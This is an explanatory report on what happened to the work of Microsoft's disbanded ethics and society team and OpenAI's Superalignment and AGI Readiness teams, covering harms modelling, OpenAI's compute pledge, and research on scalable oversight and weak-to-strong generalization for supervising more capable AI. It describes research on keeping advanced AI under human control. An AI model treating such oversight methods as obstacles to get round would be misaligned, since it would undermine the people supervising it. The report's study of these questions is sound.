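# What happened to the problems of disbanded safety teams at OpenAI and Microsoft

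## The three teams and how a problem can be traced

Microsoft and OpenAI closed three teams whose job was to think about what could go wrong with artificial intelligence. Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in March 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and had received billions of dollars in investment from Microsoft, disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. Each time, the company or the team's departing leader said that at least part of the work would continue elsewhere in the organization.

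OpenAI and Microsoft disbanded the teams, but someone still has to work out whether an image generator will hurt illustrators, or how to check a system's output when it goes beyond the checker's own knowledge. This report traces who, if anyone, works on these problems now.

| Team | Company | Dates | Approximate size | Purpose | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society | Microsoft | By February 2019 to March 2023 | 30 in 2020; 7 from October 2022 | Carrying the company's AI principles into the design of its products | Microsoft moved most members to other teams, then laid off the rest |
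| Superalignment | OpenAI | July 2023 to May 2024 | 25 at the end | Finding, within four years, ways to control AI systems much smarter than people | Both leaders resigned; OpenAI told the remaining staff it was reassigning them |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI | By 2024 to October 2024 | Unknown | Preparing OpenAI, and the world outside it, for increasingly capable AI | Its leader resigned; OpenAI divided the team among others |

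Some of these entries are more reliable than others. The Microsoft headcounts come from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a newsletter report that drew on current and former employees. The Microsoft start date is the latest possible one, based on Mira Lane's appearance as the group's director in February 2019 on a podcast, TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* (2019). Superalignment is the best documented. OpenAI's dated launch post, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), names two leaders and gives a deadline, and Kahn (2024) gives a headcount in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. AGI Readiness is less well documented. Its leader, Miles Brundage, described what the team had done and where its parts would go in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, but he gave no headcount and no founding date, saying only that he had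 led a Policy Research team before it.

The three teams worked on quite different problems. Microsoft's team dealt with harms from current products. One former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the company's AI principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job was to show them how. OpenAI's Superalignment team dealt with systems smarter than people, which nobody had built. OpenAI wrote at the launch that this research was in addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation, so product harms were never part of the team's brief.

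AGI Readiness dealt with institutions and policy. Brundage credited the teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and with driving its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and how it was tested. The teams also published on regulation. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, a former member who testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, also raised the concern that a few companies would control a disproportionate share of AI capability. The three teams' responsibilities overlap so little that a company can hardly make up for closing one by keeping another.

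### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A common method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. When OpenAI launched Superalignment, it worried that this method works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

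Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has listed that definition alongside others, including a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, and noted that they vary. OpenAI said it chose superintelligence as Superalignment's target to stress a much higher level of capability than AGI.

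Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge and correct AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided. For example, a tenant who reads no Japanese can't tell whether the English translation of her Japanese lease gets the deposit clause right, even if the English is fluent. If a second translator goes through the lease and flags a few doubtful passages, she can ask about those, and she has some chance of settling a disagreement over one sentence.

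In scalable oversight, an AI system does the second translator's job. Jan Leike led Superalignment with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In conversation with Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he described scalable oversight in similar terms, as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from the rival laboratory Anthropic, gives the example of software, where the worry is that models will write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

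Weak-to-strong generalization starts from a gloomier assumption, that the supervisor stays bad at the job. Researchers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, mistakes included, and see whether the stronger model ends up better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for the systems that people may have to supervise. The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

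PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

In a made-up example, the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. The strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak supervisor's labels, which closes 15 points of the 20-point gap and gives a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

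Both problems mattered to Superalignment's stated goal, an automated alignment researcher. This AI system would do alignment research at roughly human level and then work on aligning its more capable successors. Leike told Filan that such a system might do the work of millions of people, and that nobody could look at all of it and give detailed feedback. So the plan needed scalable oversight for the work people could inspect with help, and an understanding of generalization for the work they could not supervise at all.

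AGI readiness is the loosest of these terms. Brundage used it as shorthand for being prepared to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He divided it into OpenAI's readiness to handle such systems and the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. He was uneasy with the term "AGI" because he thought it suggested a single threshold rather than many levels. The division matters when a team closes because the company can transfer its internal preparations to another department, but it was never solely responsible for the world's readiness.

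### Reassigned, dropped or moved outside

After a team is disbanded, a problem it worked on counts as reassigned if it has a named owner inside the company and work on it visibly continues. It counts as dropped if outsiders can find no owner, resources or output for it there. It counts as moved outside if former members of the team continue the same work at another organization. Four kinds of evidence, some better than others, help classify a problem: a named owner, staff or compute (the computing power used for AI research), published output, and authorship by former members.

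Brundage's announcement was clearer about who would take over some of the team's work than about the rest. He wrote that the team's economists would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, so anyone can later ask what became of the work under him. Some other projects would go to the Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building, and these would have been nearly as easy to trace if Brundage had named them. Everyone else would join "other teams", and Fortune (2024) noted at the time that he had not specified how OpenAI was redeploying them.

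Resources ought to be better evidence than a title, but companies can announce them without delivering them, so a pledge is at most evidence of intention. OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to that.

In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Microsoft's head of responsible AI put the number of people working in that area at nearly 350, 129 of them full time. That is a substantial commitment, but the figure includes people in policy, engineering, research and sales, and it doesn't show how many of them do what the ethics and society team did.

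Published work is probably the best way to trace a technical problem, because a paper has a date, a method and a list of authors. Superalignment released its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, five months after the team launched, and readers can compare that paper with anything OpenAI has published on the subject since.

Publications are a poorer guide to the work of Microsoft's team, because much of its effort went into advising product groups, which outsiders rarely see. The team also released a toolkit, which Microsoft presented on its design site. It included Harms Modeling, Community Jury and Judgment Call, a card game that helped designers imagine how a product might hurt people. A toolkit can stay online for years without anyone continuing the work behind it.

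Authorship connects a problem to the people who used to work on it. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by August of that year, and a reader can look for their names on later papers from other laboratories. For *End of an Era*, a report in the newsletter Obsolete, the writer took four papers that Brundage had co-authored in 2019 and 2020 and counted 29 OpenAI authors, possibly with some overlap, of whom five were still at the company in October 2024. He conceded that five years is a long time at a startup, so the count means little by itself. A researcher's first paper after a move may also report experiments from the old job.

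The clearest sign of a problem moving outside OpenAI is Leike's move to Anthropic, which he joined within two weeks of resigning. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he wrote that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which were the core of Superalignment's programme. The post only announces this work, so papers are needed to show that the team carried it out.

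One problem can have more than one of these outcomes. After Leike left, some of the colleagues who stayed at OpenAI may have continued working on scalable oversight. AGI Readiness's work was split up more visibly. Economic research stayed in the company under Chatterji, Brundage left to do policy research and advocacy in the nonprofit sector, and some pieces may have ended up with no owner. A single verdict on the team would hide these differences, and it could quickly go out of date because an owner whom a company names one year may be gone the next.

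### What public sources leave open

"Dropped" is the hardest of the three verdicts to establish because work can continue without being published. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and Brundage gave the constraints on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving. A lack of new papers is still some evidence that work was dropped, particularly if the team used to publish quickly, but it is far from proof. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected sharing safety research to become more important over time, so a lack of safety papers from OpenAI is stronger evidence than a lack of papers on how it builds its models.

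A company's statement that it has "integrated" a team's work does not show that the work continues, either. OpenAI said that Superalignment's work would be more deeply integrated with its research teams, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). That may be true, but Microsoft's case is a reason to wait for evidence. In October 2022 a corporate vice president, John Montgomery, assured the ethics and society team that it was "evolving" towards the product groups and was not going away. About five months later the company eliminated it. Montgomery may well have believed what he said, and most of the members did transfer to other parts of Microsoft, but people who change teams can end up working on something else.

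Campbell's testimony suggests a similar gap at OpenAI. Brundage had written that the company would distribute the readiness staff among other teams. Campbell recalled that members had the chance to find other jobs inside OpenAI, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

The evidence against the companies also has weaknesses. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, so outsiders can check neither side's account. Some reported dates are wrong too. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her own team and Superalignment, but Superalignment had closed that May. According to Courthouse News, she testified that she left at the end of 2024, after two safety teams had closed. This fits the other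 records, so the error may be the Piedmont Exedra reporter's rather than hers. Reports from the time are a safer guide to dates.

Another laboratory may also have been working on a problem before anyone moved there. Data Phoenix, a newsletter relaying another outlet's report, wrote that Anthropic already had researchers working on scalable oversight and expected them to report to Leike. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and a related method before he joined OpenAI in 2021, and OpenAI staffed Superalignment partly from its existing alignment team. If former Superalignment researchers sign an Anthropic paper on scalable oversight, that is good evidence that they continued working on the problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have left the problem alone if they had stayed at OpenAI.

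## Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's rules on responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI, which still exists, sets those rules for the whole company. The team belonged to Microsoft's Cognition group, which researched and built AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, a news summary from March 2023.

Microsoft's ethics and society team worked with the people building products to apply the company's principles to specific design decisions. The principles call for fairness and accountability, but they don't specify, for example, whether users of an image generator should be able to type in a living painter's name. The team included user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists, according to *Responsible innovation*, an essay by the team's leader on Microsoft's design site. A former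 employee told Platformer that the team also created rules in areas that had none.

### How the team worked

The team's best-known method was Judgment Call, a role-playing game. According to UXP2's short guide, *Judgment Call The Game*, players start by choosing a product and listing the people it affects directly, affects indirectly and excludes. Each player then draws cards that include a star rating, a stakeholder and one of Microsoft's principles, and writes a review of the product as that stakeholder.

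For an image generator, a designer might draw cards for one star, a freelance illustrator and accountability. She would then have to write an angry review as the illustrator, who has never used the product and never will. Ordinary user research could easily miss the illustrator because it tends to start with customers. The team's leader cautioned that the game did not replace proper user research.

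Harms Modeling was more systematic. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* gives product teams sentences to complete about the intended use, an unintended use, a system error and deliberate misuse. For the image generator, a completed sentence about the intended use might read, "If a publisher uses the tool to make a book cover, then an illustrator could lose the commission." One about misuse might read, "If a forger uses the tool, then they could pass off fakes as a living painter's work." The team then judges how severe, widespread, likely and frequent each harm would be.

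The leader compared harms modelling to threat modelling, in which software engineers work out, before releasing a system, how an attacker might get into it. Threat modelling had become a standard part of software development, and the leader wanted harms modelling to become the equivalent for ethics.

Both exercises depend on what employees can imagine, and the leader acknowledged that employees' own experience limits their imagination. The third method, Community Jury, therefore brought in people whom the technology would affect. These jurors heard from experts on the product team, deliberated under a neutral moderator and worked on solutions with the product's makers. The team recommended sessions of at least an hour and a half to three hours, to give jurors time to absorb unfamiliar material.

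These methods spread beyond the team that invented them. The World Economic Forum (2021) listed Judgment Call and Community Jury among the tools that helped Microsoft's product teams consider the consequences of their work. It is much harder to establish how often either method changed a product.

### The reorganization and the layoffs

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team, which once had about 30 members, to about seven. John Montgomery, the vice president who announced the change, told staff at a meeting that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very strong pressure on the company to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands" at high speed. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting.

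One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always been concerned with Microsoft's negative effects on society. He declined, saying that the pressures remained the same and that the employee did not have his view of them. He described the change as moving abilities and responsibilities from a central hub to the product teams. In the passages that Platformer quoted, he did not claim that the team had done its job badly or finished it.

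Potential revenue helps explain why Microsoft hurried. When it relaunched its Bing search engine with AI in early 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Team members said that they generally tried to support product development, but that executives lost interest in long-term thinking as the company raced to release AI tools before its rivals.

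The remaining members found that they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told them on a video call, billed as a "business critical update", that it was eliminating the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. One member said the team's elimination left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and the public to risk.

Microsoft replied that its investment in responsible AI was growing, and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on its principles in the product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), a spokesperson said that this growth had sometimes meant changing team structures, and that the Office supported the whole company, for example by reviewing sensitive uses of AI. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and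 technology, told Meyer that Microsoft's approach was probably not stable in the long term without the extra central team.

Microsoft and its former employees were partly arguing about different things. The company defended the total amount of work it did on responsible AI, while the employees complained about losing one kind of work, helping designers at the start of a project. Microsoft could have hired many more reviewers and still have had fewer people giving that help.

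### The warning about living artists

Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, was one of Microsoft's first public products built with OpenAI and originally used OpenAI's DALL-E system. In 2022 the ethics and society team wrote a memo about the tool's risks, and Platformer later described the memo.

In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that the researchers found almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They warned that this could hurt artists financially and that complaints from artists would damage Microsoft's brand. They may have emphasized the brand because a product group in a hurry had more reason to listen to a warning about its own reputation.

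The team also discussed image ownership in the memo. OpenAI had changed its terms to give DALL-E users full ownership of the images they created. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to tell someone that they fully owned a picture if the system had replicated another person's work. It added that few artists had probably consented to the use of their work as training data. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of another image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million of Getty's images.

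The team proposed that Microsoft block prompts that used the names of living artists, or create a marketplace that offered an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name. Blocking names would make imitation harder, although users could still describe a style without naming anyone. A marketplace wouldn't prevent imitation, but it might help the artist sell some work.

Employees said Microsoft adopted neither proposal before launching the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the same month it broke up most of the team. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted its responsible AI team to do more work. Both accounts may be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes. Platformer's report doesn't specify any, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have helped illustrators.

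By 2023 Microsoft was attaching sealed metadata to Bing Image Creator's pictures that recorded where they came from, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). This could help a buyer check whether a painting is genuine, but it does little for an illustrator whose client knowingly accepts a cheap imitation.

In 2024 Microsoft also instructed its image tools to refuse requests to depict that year's election candidates by name, a block similar to the one the team had proposed for artists two years earlier. There are far more living artists than candidates, and imitating a style is different from depicting a person, but the instruction suggests that Microsoft could restrict names in prompts when it considered the harm serious enough.

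Bing Image Creator now also uses Microsoft's own model, MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026. A case study in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists the key risks as explicit violence, nudity and child safety. Developers filtered the training data for harmful content, and automated filters check both the prompts and the finished pictures. Staff also reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand.

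The case study shows that the developers concentrated on harms a reviewer can see in a picture, but not whether the product accepts a living painter's name. A pleasant watercolour in the style of a working illustrator would pass a check for violence or nudity. The harm in the team's memo comes from thousands of such pictures replacing commissions, so somebody has to think of it before testing starts.

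### Rules and reviews since 2023

The Office of Responsible AI was already writing rules before the layoffs. Its main document is the Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for Microsoft teams building AI systems. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, published a revised one in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. By its 2025 report, Microsoft had a set procedure for new policies. The Office chooses a subject, consults researchers, engineers and lawyers, and leads the drafting, while a separate engineering team prepares tools and technical instructions.

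In 2026 Microsoft described a rebuilt Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams had helped develop. Some of its requirements apply to every AI model, platform or application, and others only in particular situations, such as when a system can act on its own or hold emotionally sensitive conversations. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's post about the report, says the company has tied governance more closely to engineers' ordinary work.

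Product teams also receive guidance that turns the Standard's requirements into engineering instructions, which covers some of the help that the ethics and society team used to give. Rule-writing therefore counts as reassigned, although the Office already owned most of it. The Office's output since 2023 is easy to see.

Product review also has a clear owner. Under the Standard, work on a generative AI application begins with an impact assessment, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* has sections on potential harms, preliminary mitigations and signing off. The assessment covers what could go wrong, as Harms Modeling does, but it is compulsory.

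The Office gives extra scrutiny to what it calls sensitive uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The Office has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In those twelve months, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. Its red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, ran 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

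These numbers show a working review system much larger than a team of 30 could have run. They don't measure how often a review changed or stopped a product. It also isn't clear that a sensitive-use review would have caught the problem with Bing Image Creator. Artists losing commissions to an image generator might count as an effect on "life opportunities", but Microsoft's example of that category is a system that prioritizes access to healthcare. The broader review of generative AI would cover an image generator, but its value to artists would depend on whether reviewers considered the effects on them.

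The Responsible AI Council, at the top of this system, is led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery had cited in 2022. Scott's position gives the council the authority to delay a product, but it also means that one of the people responsible for restraint has strong reasons to want a quick release.

Staff numbers are a weaker guide than the procedures. In its 2024 report, Microsoft said its responsible AI community had grown from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023. More than half worked on responsible AI full time, and the additions included both existing employees and new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024).

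If Microsoft used the same definitions as in 2023, the number of full-time staff rose from 129 to more than 200. The whole community grew by less than that, so either some part-time members became full time or Microsoft changed how it counted. Comparisons are difficult because the company's 2025 description of the community was broad, covering the Office, representatives in the product divisions, an engineering team, the red team and Microsoft Research.

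*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimates that the 400 people amounted to about 300 full-time jobs. It compares this with an outside count of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concludes that at most 4% of the AI workforce was working on responsibility. The estimate is rough but a useful corrective to the headcount alone. Even so, the number and range of reviews are enough to count product review as reassigned.

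### Early design advice

The team was unusual in helping designers imagine harms while a product was still easy to change, and this function is the hardest to trace. One way to trace it is through the team's three published methods. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the toolkit's page for developers, still listed Judgment Call, Community Jury and Harms Modeling. By July 2025, Microsoft had rewritten the page around "responsible engineering" and removed Judgment Call and Community Jury. Harms Modeling was still there in May 2026.

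Microsoft may still use the other two methods internally, but they no longer appear on the page. One asked employees to speak as somebody else, and the other asked them to meet the people affected. Harms modelling, which stayed on the page, is the closest of the three to existing engineering practice, but it has not achieved the status that the team's leader hoped for. Microsoft calls it an "informal framework", whereas it said in its 2024 report that product teams must carry out threat modelling for security.

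The company's responsible AI "champions" could give early advice. Under a programme it has run since 2020, these employees in the product groups provide expertise and help colleagues follow the Standard. Montgomery promised roughly this arrangement in 2022. But a champion's job is to help put the company's policy into practice, which may leave little time for harms that the policy doesn't mention.

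The Emerging Technologies program comes closer to the old team's work. Microsoft says the Office launched it in 2025 to examine new capabilities and guide product teams before any formal policy exists. Its subjects include AI systems that remember their users and systems that operate a computer on their own. This kind of early advice seems to predate the program, since the 2025 report credited a similarly named team with giving it in 2024.

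The developers of Copilot Health, a service that answers people's medical questions, received the kind of early advice that ethics and society used to offer. They worked with the Office to identify risks, including the risk that a user would leave out an important detail, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. So they designed the service to ask follow-up questions. They also consulted Microsoft's disability and accessibility teams early in development.

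The person at risk in that example, however, is the user, whom the maker of a health product has strong reason to protect. The illustrator in the Bing memo was not a customer, and protecting her might have made the product less attractive to customers. Early advice on new capabilities and sensitive products counts as reassigned. There is much less evidence that anyone took over the work on harms to people who aren't customers, and Microsoft has probably dropped it as a distinct job, even if individual employees still raise the subject.

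Former members of the team may be among those employees, since the people transferred in 2022 stayed at Microsoft, at least for a time. Platformer did not report which groups they joined or where the last seven members went.

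## The end of Superalignment and the fate of its resources

OpenAI made public promises about Superalignment's leadership, deadline and budget, so outsiders can check more of what happened to it than they can with Microsoft's team. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI gave the team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had made the problem his main research focus, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

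OpenAI's standard for success was to convince other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and admitted that the team might fail.

Leike wrote when Superalignment launched that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI therefore had no older alignment team to send them back to when it closed the group ten months later.

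### What the 20% meant

In July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. "To date" meant that the pledge was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had already secured and would not grow as it acquired more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100,000 chips when it made the promise. The promise would commit 20,000 of them to alignment research. If OpenAI's supply later grew to 500,000 chips, those 20,000 would be only 4% of the total. To keep alignment's share at 20%, OpenAI would have to provide 100,000 chips.

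Readers could easily miss the difference. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", wording that could include chips OpenAI hadn't bought yet. Even Leike left out the qualification when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In the invented example, OpenAI could have supplied 1,000 chips in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule when it disbanded the team. The same source said the company had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%, so even the team would have struggled to prove a breach.

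### The resignations

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board. Some reports said he continued to lead Superalignment remotely, but Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and had no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving. If they are right, Leike led the team alone for about half of its existence.

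Sutskever's relations with Altman had broken down well before the vote. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year beforehand. He also said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying".

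OpenAI announced Superalignment in the middle of that period, so one of the two people responsible for getting the team its compute was already considering whether to remove the chief executive. Altman may not have known this, and the testimony doesn't show that the conflict affected the team's budget before November. But the timing makes the arrangement look fragile from the start.

Other safety researchers left before the two leaders did. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, named William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the last of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance rather than in Superalignment, told Vox that he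 had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Sutskever and Leike both announced their resignations on Tuesday, 14 May 2024. Kahn dated Leike's announcement to that Friday, but Hetzner quoted it in an article published on the Wednesday. Sutskever wrote warmly about the company, saying he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He endorsed Altman and said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. His testimony two years later suggests that he left a good deal out of this announcement.

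Leike gave his reasons that Friday in a series of posts on X. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Gizmodo reported that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into security, safety and alignment.

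Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer response signed by him and Altman. According to Axios, they said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and wrote that empirical understanding could help determine how to proceed.

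Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work for more powerful ones. If so, Altman and Brockman were answering a complaint about neglected long-term research by describing a different kind of safety work. Testing the next model is valuable and may teach researchers something about later ones. But OpenAI had founded Superalignment because it expected existing methods to fail on systems that people could no longer supervise, and tests of weaker systems can easily miss that failure.

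OpenAI also said that it had begun integrating the team into its other research groups "weeks ago", before either leader resigned. Kahn reported that the company told the remaining members about the disbanding after Leike had gone. Both could be true if managers started moving people or projects without announcing that the team would close. In that case, the resignations didn't cause the reorganization, and the reorganization may have contributed to Leike's decision. The order of events isn't clear from the public record.

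### What became of the compute

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported how the team had run short of compute. OpenAI reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, to start new projects. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests, even though the team was using far less than the promised 20%.

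Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's questions. The team still published its weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and several thought Superalignment had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had affected the team from the beginning. The second account is worse for OpenAI, because it would mean the company failed to support the team even while its chief scientist was there to speak for it.

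Two months later, five US senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was providing.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company still upheld the commitment. He described it as allocating at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period". He added that it had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same point in a post the next day, as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

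The 2023 announcement gives this reading some support. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but also said it expected many teams to contribute, so a superintelligence alignment project in another department could fairly have counted towards the 20%.

But Kwon went further by replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, though the announcement had distinguished the two. Under his definition, the company could count compute used to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, which it would have needed anyway to sell the product.

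His "multi-year period" was also vaguer than the original four years, and in his answer on the pledge he didn't say how much compute OpenAI had used so far. He disputed what the company had promised the team but not how much the team had received, so his letter doesn't contradict Kahn's sources on that central fact.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise therefore depends on how one reads it. Most people who read the announcement would have expected Superalignment itself to get the 20%, and on that reading Kahn's sources describe a broken promise. On the most literal reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use a fixed amount of compute on superintelligence alignment in any department. That amount may now be a small part of its total compute, so the company could meet the pledge fairly easily. It does not appear to have published figures that would let anyone check.

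The 2026 trial revealed more about the team's importance than its budget. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He had helped found the team, so his opinion is unsurprising, but he was also the company's chief scientist and knew what its other researchers were doing.

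Rosie Campbell, formerly of the AGI Readiness team, testified that it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission without the kind of work that her team and Superalignment had done (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Under cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as the capacity OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. The lawyer was presumably suggesting that OpenAI needed commercial partners to pursue its mission. It may have, but that doesn't address Leike's complaint about how the company divided its compute.

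The court did not need to resolve any of this, because Musk's case concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company. The judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to ABC News. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The outcome is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

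### The Fast Grants

Superalignment also had money for researchers outside the company. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched a $10 million grant programme, described in OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The programme offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

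The programme covered the team's subjects, including weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight, as well as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The $10 million would pay for five of the largest grants or 100 of the smallest.

OpenAI closed applications for Fast Grants in February 2024 and had promised answers within four weeks, so it should have made most of its decisions before the team broke up. Papers published since then have acknowledged the grants, so at least some of the money reached researchers. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of recipients or the total it paid. By mid-May, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Leike and Sutskever, four of the 18 contributors named on the launch page, had left the company.

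No second round seems to have followed, and the programme that carried Superalignment's name has apparently ended, but OpenAI still funds outside alignment research. It committed $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, and its first round went to projects in eight countries.

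### Where the people went

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible advantages in moving the team's researchers into OpenAI's broader research division, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to a Wired report cited by Gizmodo. Schulman already led the team that fine-tuned models after their initial training. He was a plausible choice, since much of the work of making a model follow instructions happens at that stage. But his team also had to prepare products for release. Gizmodo wrote that it was unclear who at OpenAI would continue the weak-to-strong research.

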